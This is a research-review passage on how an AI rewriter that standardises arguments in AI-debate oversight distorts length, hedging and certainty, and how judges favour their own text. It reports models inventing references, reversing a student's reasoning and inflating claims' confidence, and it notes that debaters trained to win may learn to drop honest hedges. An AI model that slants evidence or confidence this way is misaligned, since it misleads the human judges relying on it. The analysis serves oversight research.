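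To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers sampled up to 32 arguments and kept the one that a separate model rated most convincing. This made model judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. But when a single adviser argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. These debaters could choose better evidence, whereas most of the manipulations at Brown changed how a side presented a fixed set of facts.

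When parts of the debate were removed, model judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Debaters on the wrong side could mislead more through their own prose than through quotations. A rewriter works on that prose, and it could do further damage if it also paraphrased the quotations.

In later comparisons, people are no longer consistently more accurate than model judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. After reading debates about factual claims, these participants were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. Model judges scored 69.8% by default and 78.5% when their prompts described a person's background and beliefs.

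Human and model judges can be equally accurate but swayed by different things. Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give model judges false beliefs. With these beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Without false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Because models differ this much, a test with one model judge may miss a slant that would sway people, or detect one that wouldn't.

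## Changes in length

In *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), the most detailed test on arguments, language models asked to improve written arguments usually made them shorter. Only very short arguments grew. This contradicts the simplest prediction, that a model that prefers long texts when it judges will lengthen whatever it rewrites. In a debate between a long argument and a short one, such rewriting would bring the two lengths closer together. That could remove an unfair advantage, but it could also take substance from the longer side.

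### The CLEAR experiments

Huber and Niklaus used three collections of arguments. ArgRewrite V.2 contains essays that 86 students wrote for or against self-driving cars, each in three successive drafts. They analysed the first, second and third drafts as separate sets. The Argument Annotated Essays are 402 shorter student essays. The Microtexts are 89 arguments of about four sentences each, in English and German.

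The researchers tested six open models with five ways of prompting them. They excluded two small models from the analysis because their text was barely legible. The other four date from 2024, and the detailed results come from the largest, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its prompt gave the topic and three examples of improvements, then asked for a better argument. The prompt did not mention length.

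CLEAR compares each original with its rewrite on 57 measures. Fourteen concern words, 15 sentence structure and 22 meaning. Two score persuasion and coherence, and the other four count the sentences that serve as main claims, claims, premises or none of these. The table gives averages per text for Llama 3.1.

| Set | Original length (characters) | Rewritten length | Change in length | Sentence merges | Change in premises |
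|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRewrite, draft 1 | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25% | 5.5 | −4.9 |
| ArgRewrite, draft 2 | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27% | 6.8 | −6.6 |
| ArgRewrite, draft 3 | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37% | 7.8 | −8.9 |
| Argument Annotated Essays | 1,920 | 1,830 | −5% | 3.1 | −2.5 |
| Microtexts | 472 | 662 | +40% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Rewriting made the texts more similar in length. The average third draft was almost nine times as long as the average Microtext before rewriting and less than four times as long afterwards. The gap between the first and third drafts shrank from about 950 characters to about 200. Texts that were originally longer still tended to be longer after rewriting, with a correlation of 0.84 between original and rewritten length across the four models.

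To test for length bias, Huber and Niklaus checked whether a text's original length predicted how a model changed it. This is narrower than testing whether a judge prefers long texts, though a model that rated long texts highly might leave them alone. Original length had almost no correlation with the gain in persuasion (0.01) or coherence (−0.04). It did correlate with the number of merges (0.64), but a longer text also has more sentences to merge. Huber and Niklaus concluded that the models had no length bias.

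This test does not measure which text the same models would choose as judges. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the model that shortened these essays, strongly preferred padded answers. A model that prefers longer text as a judge therefore does not necessarily lengthen the text it rewrites.

### Newer models and other instructions

Recent models also tend to shorten texts slightly when told to preserve the content. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote 496 news articles with instructions to cover the same facts and omit nothing of substance. The average article length fell by about 3%, from 511 words to 496. But the average word grew from 4.95 to 5.25 characters, so the total number of letters probably rose a little.

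In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to polish paragraphs from computer science papers, with no other instructions. The original paragraphs averaged 128 words, and the models' rewrites averaged 117 to 119. After two more rounds of polishing, the averages were 112 to 117 words, and the rewrites had dropped no more than 2% of the original claims.

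By contrast, when the same models first listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a reviewer would and then revised it in response, the paragraphs grew to two to three times their original length after three rounds, but lost 24% to 30% of their original claims. In a sample of dropped claims that the researchers read, definitions and statements of scope had replaced about half.

Older models also slightly shorten another kind of text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used a collection of model-rewritten passages that were generally shorter than the human originals, so the researchers had to request longer versions for a fair comparison.

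The instruction seems to affect length at least as much as the model does. A model standardising arguments is told to restate them, which is closer to polishing than to improving, so it may change lengths less than models did in the CLEAR experiments. But none of the newer length measurements used arguments, and also telling the model to write the clearest or strongest version of each case could bring back the larger changes.

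### What a narrower gap does to a debate

Suppose one side writes 100 words and the other 400. If the first argument grows by 40% and the second shrinks by 25%, they end up at 140 and 300 words. The longer text goes from 4 times the length of the shorter one to about 2.1 times.

Suppose also that each doubling of length adds 0.2 to an argument's persuasive strength, regardless of its content. Length alone then gives the longer side an advantage of 0.4, which rewriting reduces to 0.22. If the two cases are equally good, the longer side's chance of winning falls from 60% to 55%, when it should be 50%.

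Now suppose that the longer argument contained two extra reasons, worth 0.3 each. Its lead before rewriting was 1.0, which gives it a 73% chance of winning, or 65% without the effect of length. If the rewriter cuts both reasons, the chance falls to the same 55%. It would be impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether the rewriter had removed padding or evidence.

The drop in premises in CLEAR suggests that some evidence may be lost, but it is a poor measure of how much. The classifier labels whole sentences, so two premises in one merged sentence count as one. The third drafts lost 8.9 premises on average, and Llama 3.1 made 7.8 merges per essay but deleted less than one sentence outright, so merging could explain most of the drop. But merging sentences saves few characters, and these essays lost 37% of theirs, so a good deal of wording must have been cut too. Huber and Niklaus interpret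 this mostly as the removal of fluff.

They also used a parser to label how the parts of a text relate, for example as a cause or a condition, and these results are less reassuring. In the four sets of essays, conditions fell by 78% to 87%, explanations by 55% to 70%, and causes by 51% to 60%. The falls were this large even in the Argument Annotated Essays, whose total length hardly changed. The parser identifies relations correctly only about 58% of the time, and a rewrite can imply a link without stating it. But explicit links are part of an argument's substance. If "takings rose because the street closed" becomes "the street closed and takings rose", the connection is vague and a judge has less to dispute.

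Rewriting may also change the substance of the short side's argument. Llama 3.1's versions of the Microtexts contained 1.1 more claims on average, in about the same number of sentences. The sentences were longer, and fewer lacked an argumentative role. The model may have turned background remarks into assertions that the writer never made. In some longer texts that cited references, it also invented new ones, which would be false evidence in a debate.

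### Persuasion scores and tone

Shorter texts did not receive lower persuasion scores. Huber and Niklaus prompted models to rate each text from 1 to 5 in the role of a writing lecturer. Llama 3.1's rewrites raised the average persuasion score by 91% on the second ArgRewrite drafts, 33% on the Argument Annotated Essays and 31% on the Microtexts. The second drafts gained the most, although the researchers had expected the rough first drafts to do so. Scores fell only with OLMo, a smaller model, which lowered them slightly on the first drafts and the Microtexts.

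The evidence from human readers is limited. Two of the researchers compared 20 originals per set with their rewrites, without knowing which was which. They preferred the rewrite 79% of the time and agreed with each other on about 66% of the texts. No independent readers took part, so the scores do not establish how much the rewrites would sway a human judge.

Huber and Niklaus also tested whether rewriting made texts more positive, because a more cheerful tone could weaken an argument against something. A sentiment classifier scored each English text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and they counted a change as a shift if it exceeded 20% of the original score. Of Llama 3.1's rewrites, 46% became more negative, 27% became more positive and 26% stayed about the same. The average score fell only from 0.13 to 0.11, so they found no general positive bias, although the German Microtexts became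 more positive.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found larger changes in the first drafts of the same ArgRewrite essays. They used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted positive and negative words separately. Positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent and negative words 24% to 38% more frequent. The two results are compatible because a net score can stay the same when positive and negative words both become more frequent.

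Their examples also show that a small edit can damage one side's argument. A student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to revise the grammar and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The revision kept the student's conclusion, but the reason given for it now supported the other side.

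### Do people prefer longer arguments?

Narrowing the gap in length removes an unfair advantage only if length itself persuades people. The debates at Brown University do not show whether it does, because the longer versions contained an extra reason. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984), students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. When the proposal would not affect the students personally, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if all nine were weak. When it would affect them, extra arguments helped only if they were strong.

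If this carries over to debate judging, length would help a weak case most when judges read without much care. But the longer messages in that experiment contained more points, even if they were poor ones, rather than the same points in more words.

Comparisons of AI-written texts can also confound length with quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people to choose between outputs designed to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people picked it 66.9% of the time, so they may have been responding to quality, length or both. In a follow-up, returning participants judged the pairs again after the weaker output had been made the longer one. The paper concludes that even this could not isolate a preference for length, because the longer version might contain more useful analysis and writing to a word count might change the quality in other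 ways.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics because length is easier to separate from content there. A solution can be shortened or padded and still be correct. In an argument, what counts as padding depends on the reader. A second example may be unnecessary for a judge who already accepts the point, but decisive for one who suspects that the first was a fluke. A fair experiment would therefore need readers to confirm that the long and short versions make the same points before other people judge them.

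### Word limits

An equal word limit is the obvious way to stop length from influencing the judge, and it works best when the extra words are padding. If the limit is a maximum of 200 words, the 100-word argument in the illustration can stay as it is, while the 400-word argument must lose half its text. If 200 words is a target, the rewriter must also double the short argument, and since it has no new facts to add, it can only pad it or invent facts.

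A limit is also unfair when one side needs more words to make its case. In the Mill Street debate, one side can say in a single sentence that takings rose by 12% in the next town. The other side may need several sentences to explain that takings rose everywhere that year, or that the next town has a large car park behind its high street. If both get 100 words, the second side has less room for its own reasons. The rewriter then has to decide which reasons to drop, and a biased choice would be hard for the judge to see.

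When models shorten a text, they prioritize important content but still lose some of it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with and without a cue that the user prefers short answers, and counted the critical and optional items in each answer.

| Model | Median words, without and with cue | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
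| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

The models wrote answers rather than rewriting arguments, and they were given a length preference rather than a fixed limit. Still, cutting a long argument to match a short one could remove important points as well as minor ones. Shortening may also remove hedges, because they take up words without adding a reason.

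Another option is to tie the limit to each text's own length. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses a paraphrasing prompt that asks for about 85% to 115% of the original word count. This prevents large cuts and additions, but it preserves most of any unfair advantage in length. Under such a rule, the 400-word argument could end up about 3 to 5.4 times as long as the 100-word one. Keeping the length similar also does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues told models to keep to a similar word count, but the rewritten essays still differed more in meaning from the originals than the students' own revisions did.

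It may be better to give the debaters the equal limit and the rewriter the proportional one. Each side then decides which of its points to leave out, and the rewriter has little reason to cut anything. If both sides write 150 words and the rewriter stays within 15% of that, the longer text can be at most 1.35 times the length of the shorter one. A side with a more complicated case is still at a disadvantage, so the debaters' limit has to be high enough for that case, or the debate needs more rounds to finish it.

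## Changes in hedging and confidence

A rewrite can keep an argument's length and all its points but change how certain it sounds, often just by adding or removing a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as uncertain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change a text's certainty in this way when they paraphrase it. They tested scientific findings and radiology reports, not debates, but their task is close to argument standardisation because the model was supposed to change the wording but not the meaning.

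### How the study measured certainty

Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a text sounds, made by a rewriting that was meant to preserve meaning. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original x and its rewrite x′,

change in certainty = c(x′) − c(x)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which this change is not zero. It is the sum of the upward rate (the share of rewrites that sound more certain than the original) and the downward rate (the share that sound less certain).

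Scoring one text at a time was too coarse to detect small differences, so the researchers compared texts in pairs. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite without indicating which was which. The model reasoned about the signs of certainty in each and picked one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with a middle option for no clear difference. To counter position bias, it judged every pair in both orders. If the two answers favoured the same text with different strength, the weaker one counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie. For the scientific findings, the answers from the two orders conflicted in 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text.

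The researchers then checked the model judge against 129 human annotators, who each judged which of two sentences sounded more certain for 20 pairs from a set of 240. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a single annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others, so the model predicts the typical reader's judgment better than one person does.

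The measure also produces some false positives. In an early trial with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, the judge reported a rise in certainty in 9 pairs and a fall in 4. Some of the distortion reported below, and a little of its bias toward greater certainty, may come from the measurement.

### How often models changed certainty

Five models restated 397 single-sentence scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They also restated 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simpler language. The table gives the distortion rate for each task and the ratio of rises to falls in each field.

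| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Medicine, paraphrase | Medicine, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
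| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Even plain paraphrasing of a scientific finding changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On science, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it roughly equally often. On medicine, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

In a typical example of increased confidence, a study had found that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in prescribing antibiotics, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that colleagues' opinions heavily influence the decision. In another example, confidence decreased when "is therefore shown to be more effective" became "the results suggest".

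Most of the shifts were slight, and the direction of the effect is better established than its size. When the researchers counted only clear differences, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, although four of the five models still had more rises than falls. An older classifier that scores each text separately also gave lower rates for scientific paraphrases, of 25–36%.

The higher rates for news suggest that a rewriter asked for the style of a newspaper column might distort certainty more than one asked for a plain restatement. News stories written by people changed the certainty of the same findings in only 23.9% of cases, but the comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and more context.

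Shortening explains part of the tendency to raise certainty, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But the tendency remained among rewrites within one word of the original length. In news rewriting, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of these cases, so keeping length constant would not keep certainty constant. Removing randomness from the models' word choice, which some developers do to make results repeatable, increased distortion in all the models, mostly towards greater certainty.

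Arguments are usually longer than one sentence. In a further test, the models paraphrased or summarised 500 whole abstracts, and the judge compared the claims that appeared in both versions. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and certainty rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. This suggests that claims in longer texts change less often, but that the changes are more strongly skewed towards greater certainty. The researchers had not checked this version of the judge against people's judgements.

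### Larger models

Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. The next table splits the distortion rate for news rewriting into rises and falls, and orders the models in each family by size or capability.

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
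| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the small one but lowered it about as often. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, the opposite of the general pattern. When paraphrasing medical text, however, seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4, raised certainty more often than they lowered it; the exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The direction therefore depends on the model and the task, and anyone setting up a rewriting step would have to measure it for their own case. It could also differ in the newer models now in use.

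### Repeated rewriting

A debate might rewrite the same claim more than once, for example if each round begins by restating the previous one. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. With medical sentences, the rate of shifts toward greater confidence kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The rate of shifts toward less confidence stayed flat for all the models. In one chain, a statement that there "could" be fluid around the lungs changed to say that fluid "may be present", and then that it was present.

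The medical sentences had about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words as the scientific ones. This gave the models more chances to weaken them, although the two fields differ in other ways.

In a longer chain, certainty moved toward the middle instead of rising. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. Gemini 3 Flash then relayed the important parts of each version 100 times in succession. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began 4.8 points apart and ended 0.6 apart, at a moderate 4.4 or so. The most assertive texts lost 2.3 points on average, and the most tentative gained 1.7. Relaying the important parts allows more cutting than paraphrasing does, which may partly explain the difference from the medical chains.

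### A careful side and a confident side

In a debate, the average direction of changes in certainty matters less than how the rewriter treats each side, because equal changes to both sides can cancel out. Belem and colleagues' breakdown of scientific findings by how certain the original was is therefore more useful. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of findings. The models lowered certainty in 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter.

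Suppose that one debater writes a careful claim and the other a confident one, and that the two rewrites are independent. At the low end of these ranges, the careful claim rises and the confident one falls in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of pairs. At the high end, the figure is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. At least one of the two claims moves towards the other in 60% to 87.5% of pairs. Here is one in which both do:

> **Side A, before:** Closing Mill Street will definitely raise shop takings.

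> **Side A, after:** Closing Mill Street would raise shop takings.

> **Side B, before:** Closing Mill Street might push some traffic onto School Lane.

> **Side B, after:** Closing Mill Street would push some traffic onto School Lane.

A judge who reads the original arguments might guess that side A is 95% sure of its claim and side B is 40% sure. After the rewrite, both sides say "would", and the judge might guess that each is 80% sure. If side A has figures from five other towns and side B is guessing, the rewrite has removed a sign of which claim has better support.

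If side A was bluffing, removing "definitely" is the kind of improvement that argument standardisation is meant to make. But side B made an honest estimate, and the rewrite commits it to a prediction it may be unable to defend. Side A can now answer that nobody has shown that traffic would move, which would have been a weak reply to side B's original "might".

The evidence closest to a debate comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and three 2025 models produced versions that the writers could edit. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the paragraphs were written with AI.

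The gain was uneven. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those whose paragraphs had seemed confident (at the 90th) gained only 2.6. Chance may account for part of this gap, because a paragraph that gets unusually low ratings the first time will tend to get higher ones the second time. But the overall spread of the confidence ratings also narrowed.

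The figures also include cases in which the model was given only a rating or a few bullet points and wrote the argument itself. When it rewrote a full paragraph, the average change across all the rated qualities was 4.8 points, less than half the 10.5 points when it started from a rating alone. A standardising rewriter would probably have an effect closer to 4.8 points.

In all three studies, careful and confident texts became more alike, but the level of confidence they converged on differed between studies. Röttger and colleagues found that the confident writers gained slightly, whereas the most assertive sweetener texts lost more certainty than the tentative ones gained.

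### How readers respond to confidence

The debates at Brown University varied jargon and faulty reasoning, among other things, but not confidence, so the evidence on how confidence affects readers comes from other tasks. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI message about each one, and rate it again. A message could be hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). On average, beliefs moved towards the message by 10.6 points when it was hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral and 13.2 when it was emphatic. Neutral messages, but not emphatic ones, also led more people to change sides than hedged messages did.

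If debate judges respond the same way, a rewriter that made both sides neutral would help both, but it would help the hedged side more. The hedged side would gain 15.6 − 10.6 = 5.0 points and the emphatic side 15.6 − 13.2 = 2.4. The 2.4 is less certain, because the researchers compared the neutral and emphatic messages only with the hedged ones, not with each other. The participants also knew that they were reading an AI's answer and heard no opponent, so they might have treated a human debater's hedges differently.

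Röttger and colleagues also measured persuasion, with 7,996 new readers. On a 100-point scale, paragraphs written with AI moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and not significant where it had changed this little. Confidence was only one of many qualities that changed. The AI paragraphs also seemed clearer and much more informative, so confidence may not have been what persuaded people.

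Accurate hedges can help readers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted 59% of an AI partner's mistaken turns. When the researchers put hedges on exactly those turns, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. When the AI placed the hedges by its own measure of uncertainty, 69% of them fell on real mistakes. People accepted 49% of the correct turns that it hedged by mistake, against 87% without the hedge. Overall, the self-placed hedges had no statistically significant effect.

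The value of preserving hedges in a debate depends on whether the debaters use them honestly. If training rewards winning and judges discount hedged claims, debaters will learn to leave hedges out, leaving a faithful rewriter little useful information to preserve. But if some debaters still hedge honestly, a rewriter that strips their hedges removes a warning the judge could have used.

### Is this an evaluator bias?

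Models favour confident text when they judge. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed two versions of 504 conference papers. Claude Opus 5 had written both versions, with instructions to keep the scientific content. One version used few hedges and more boosters, words such as "clearly" that stress certainty. The other had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the original papers. All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. In a follow-up test with three models, adding hedges lowered the scores that all three gave, and removing boosters had less effect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports a similar preference in models that score job interviews, with averages of 3.28 for confident answers and 2.61 for hedged ones.

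Models' preference for confident text may not explain why they write confidently. Two models in the reviewing study were also among the rewriters that Belem and colleagues tested, and the one with the weaker preference for confidence leaned more toward raising certainty when rewriting. As a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confidence (7 to 1), and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest (1.3 to 1). When rewriting news sentences, Sonnet raised certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowered it, and Gemini 2.5 times as often. Two models are too few to settle the question, and Gemini's scores varied so much between repeated reviews that they may have hidden a stronger preference.

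A model might instead strengthen the claims it believes. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding. The answers hardly predicted whether certainty rose or fell, with a correlation of about −0.1. This result is mildly reassuring for debates because it suggests that a model does not automatically write more confidently for the side it agrees with. It does not show whether a model would match certainty to the requester's view.

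Another possible explanation is that models learn the conventions of each kind of text. Science journalism tends to drop hedges and radiologists use them deliberately, which fits the lower distortion in medical text. Models also seem to follow different conventions in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59% of the certainty markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers weakened the claim, while 80% of those in its Mandarin answers strengthened it.

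The other explanation is preference training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that such training makes answers more confident, probably because human raters find confident answers more helpful. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised hedging, but training a small Llama model with one of them did not make it sound more confident. Nobody has traced certainty distortion in rewriting to preference training.

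Many rewriters therefore distort certainty systematically, but this has no proven link to how they judge. The distortion can favor one side of a debate regardless of which text came first or who wrote it, so a test that swaps order or authorship would miss it.

### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three to the prompts for scientific text, one at a time: to preserve the meaning, not to make things up, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With only the first two, the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The third brought increases and decreases roughly into balance.

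Balanced errors are better than one-sided ones over many debates, but they can still distort a single debate. Suppose each side makes one claim, and rewriting has a 20% chance of raising each claim's certainty and a 20% chance of lowering it. Both claims keep their certainty in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of debates. In 48% only one of them changes, and in another 8% they move in opposite directions. The relative certainty of the two sides thus changes in at least 56% of debates, though usually by a small amount. Rises and falls could also be equal in number because careful claims become more certain and confident ones less certain, which would favour the careful side every time.

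Instructions also failed to fix a related problem studied by Röttger and colleagues, that AI made writers' political opinions seem more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect. Generating several versions and using trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position reduced it by 55%. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar check for certainty, in which a second model rejects rewrites that are more or less certain than the source. Relying on debaters to check the rewrites may not be enough, since the writers in the political study edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and a warning about distortion did not lead them to edit more.

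A more controlled method sets a target for confidence before rewriting. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a list of hedging phrases and had models rate how confident each one sounds in a range of sentences. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts that figure to match how often such answers are correct. It then finds the phrases closest to the new figure and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On question-answering tests, this improved the match between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58%. A debate rewriter has no access to the correct answer, so it would have to skip the adjustment and aim for the confidence the debater originally expressed.

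## Unequal editing of human and model-written arguments

Because a rewriter doesn't pick a winner, any preference it has for text like its own would have to show in how much it changes each argument. It might barely edit a model's argument but rewrite all of a person's. This matters most when a person debates a model, but it could also affect a debate between two models if one of them is also the rewriter.

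### Self-preference in recent judges

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate self-preference from the quality of the text. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated each answer, and the same nine models then scored all the answers. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

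Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model did. The coefficient γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answer over another answer that people rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave this bonus to their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonus for related models suggests that a rewriter might also treat a debater from the same developer differently.

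Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested newer models without relying on human ratings. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two others, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 counted as equally good. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus the share in which it picked one particular answer both times when neither was its own.

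Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them, so nobody can assume which way a given rewriter is biased.

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences in style, but it may not. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them will pick its own answers more often, even if it likes other models' bullet points just as much. Whether a model favors its own writing or only the style matters little for a debate, because the rewriter would treat a debater whose style matches its own differently in either case.

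*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style from the comparison by having each model choose 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200. A simple classifier given these choices still identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. After the researchers controlled for other differences and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the judges' preference for their own sets averaged only 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. Labelling the sets by source had a much larger effect, with a gap of 0.43 points between sets labelled as the judge's own and sets labelled as another model's.

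In a follow-up experiment closer to argument standardisation, ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a common style before the judges scored them. The label "your own" still raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and novelty scores by slightly more, but it lowered feasibility scores. A common style therefore doesn't stop labels from affecting scores. A rewriter's prompt can leave out the debaters' names, but a model that rewrites an argument in the same conversation in which it wrote it can still identify the argument as its own.

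### How much models change human and machine text

The most direct evidence of unequal editing comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*, built a detector on the observation that a model asked to rewrite a text changes human writing more than machine writing. They measured the change as

similarity = 1 − L / max(length of original, length of rewrite)

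L is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If a 400-character text needs 100 such changes and the rewrite is no longer than the original, the similarity is 0.75.

One of their examples is a pair of restaurant reviews. The human reviewer began with "Ok yeah", called the service "high falutin'" and put the praise for the burger in capitals. When asked to make the review concise and keep all the information, GPT-3.5 began its version with "Despite the pretentious service and long wait". The machine-written review already began in nearly the same way, so the model only trimmed a few words. The two rewritten reviews were much alike, but only the human one had lost its informal tone.

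Mao and colleagues trained a classifier on these similarities and measured its F1 score, which counts both missed detections and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, the classifier scored 95 on computer code, 88 on restaurant and shop reviews and 82 on scientific abstracts, but only 60 to 65 on news, stories and student essays. Labeling every text machine-written would score 67 on a set split evenly between human and machine text, so the difference in editing was probably weak for the essays, which are the closest of these texts to debate arguments.

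Later work found a clearer difference with newer models. In *Learn-to-Distance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran Raidar with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, as the rewriter. Given one random human text and one random machine text, the detector ranked them correctly about 75% of the time when GPT-3.5 had produced the machine texts, which covered 21 fields. In a separate test on news, encyclopedia text and stories, the figure was 83% to 93% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these models is current, and the two tests used different material, but there is no sign that the effect faded as models improved.

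In the second test, the machine texts were human texts that a model had rewritten, polished or expanded. So if a human debater has a model polish an argument beforehand, the rewriter may edit it as lightly as it would a model debater's argument.

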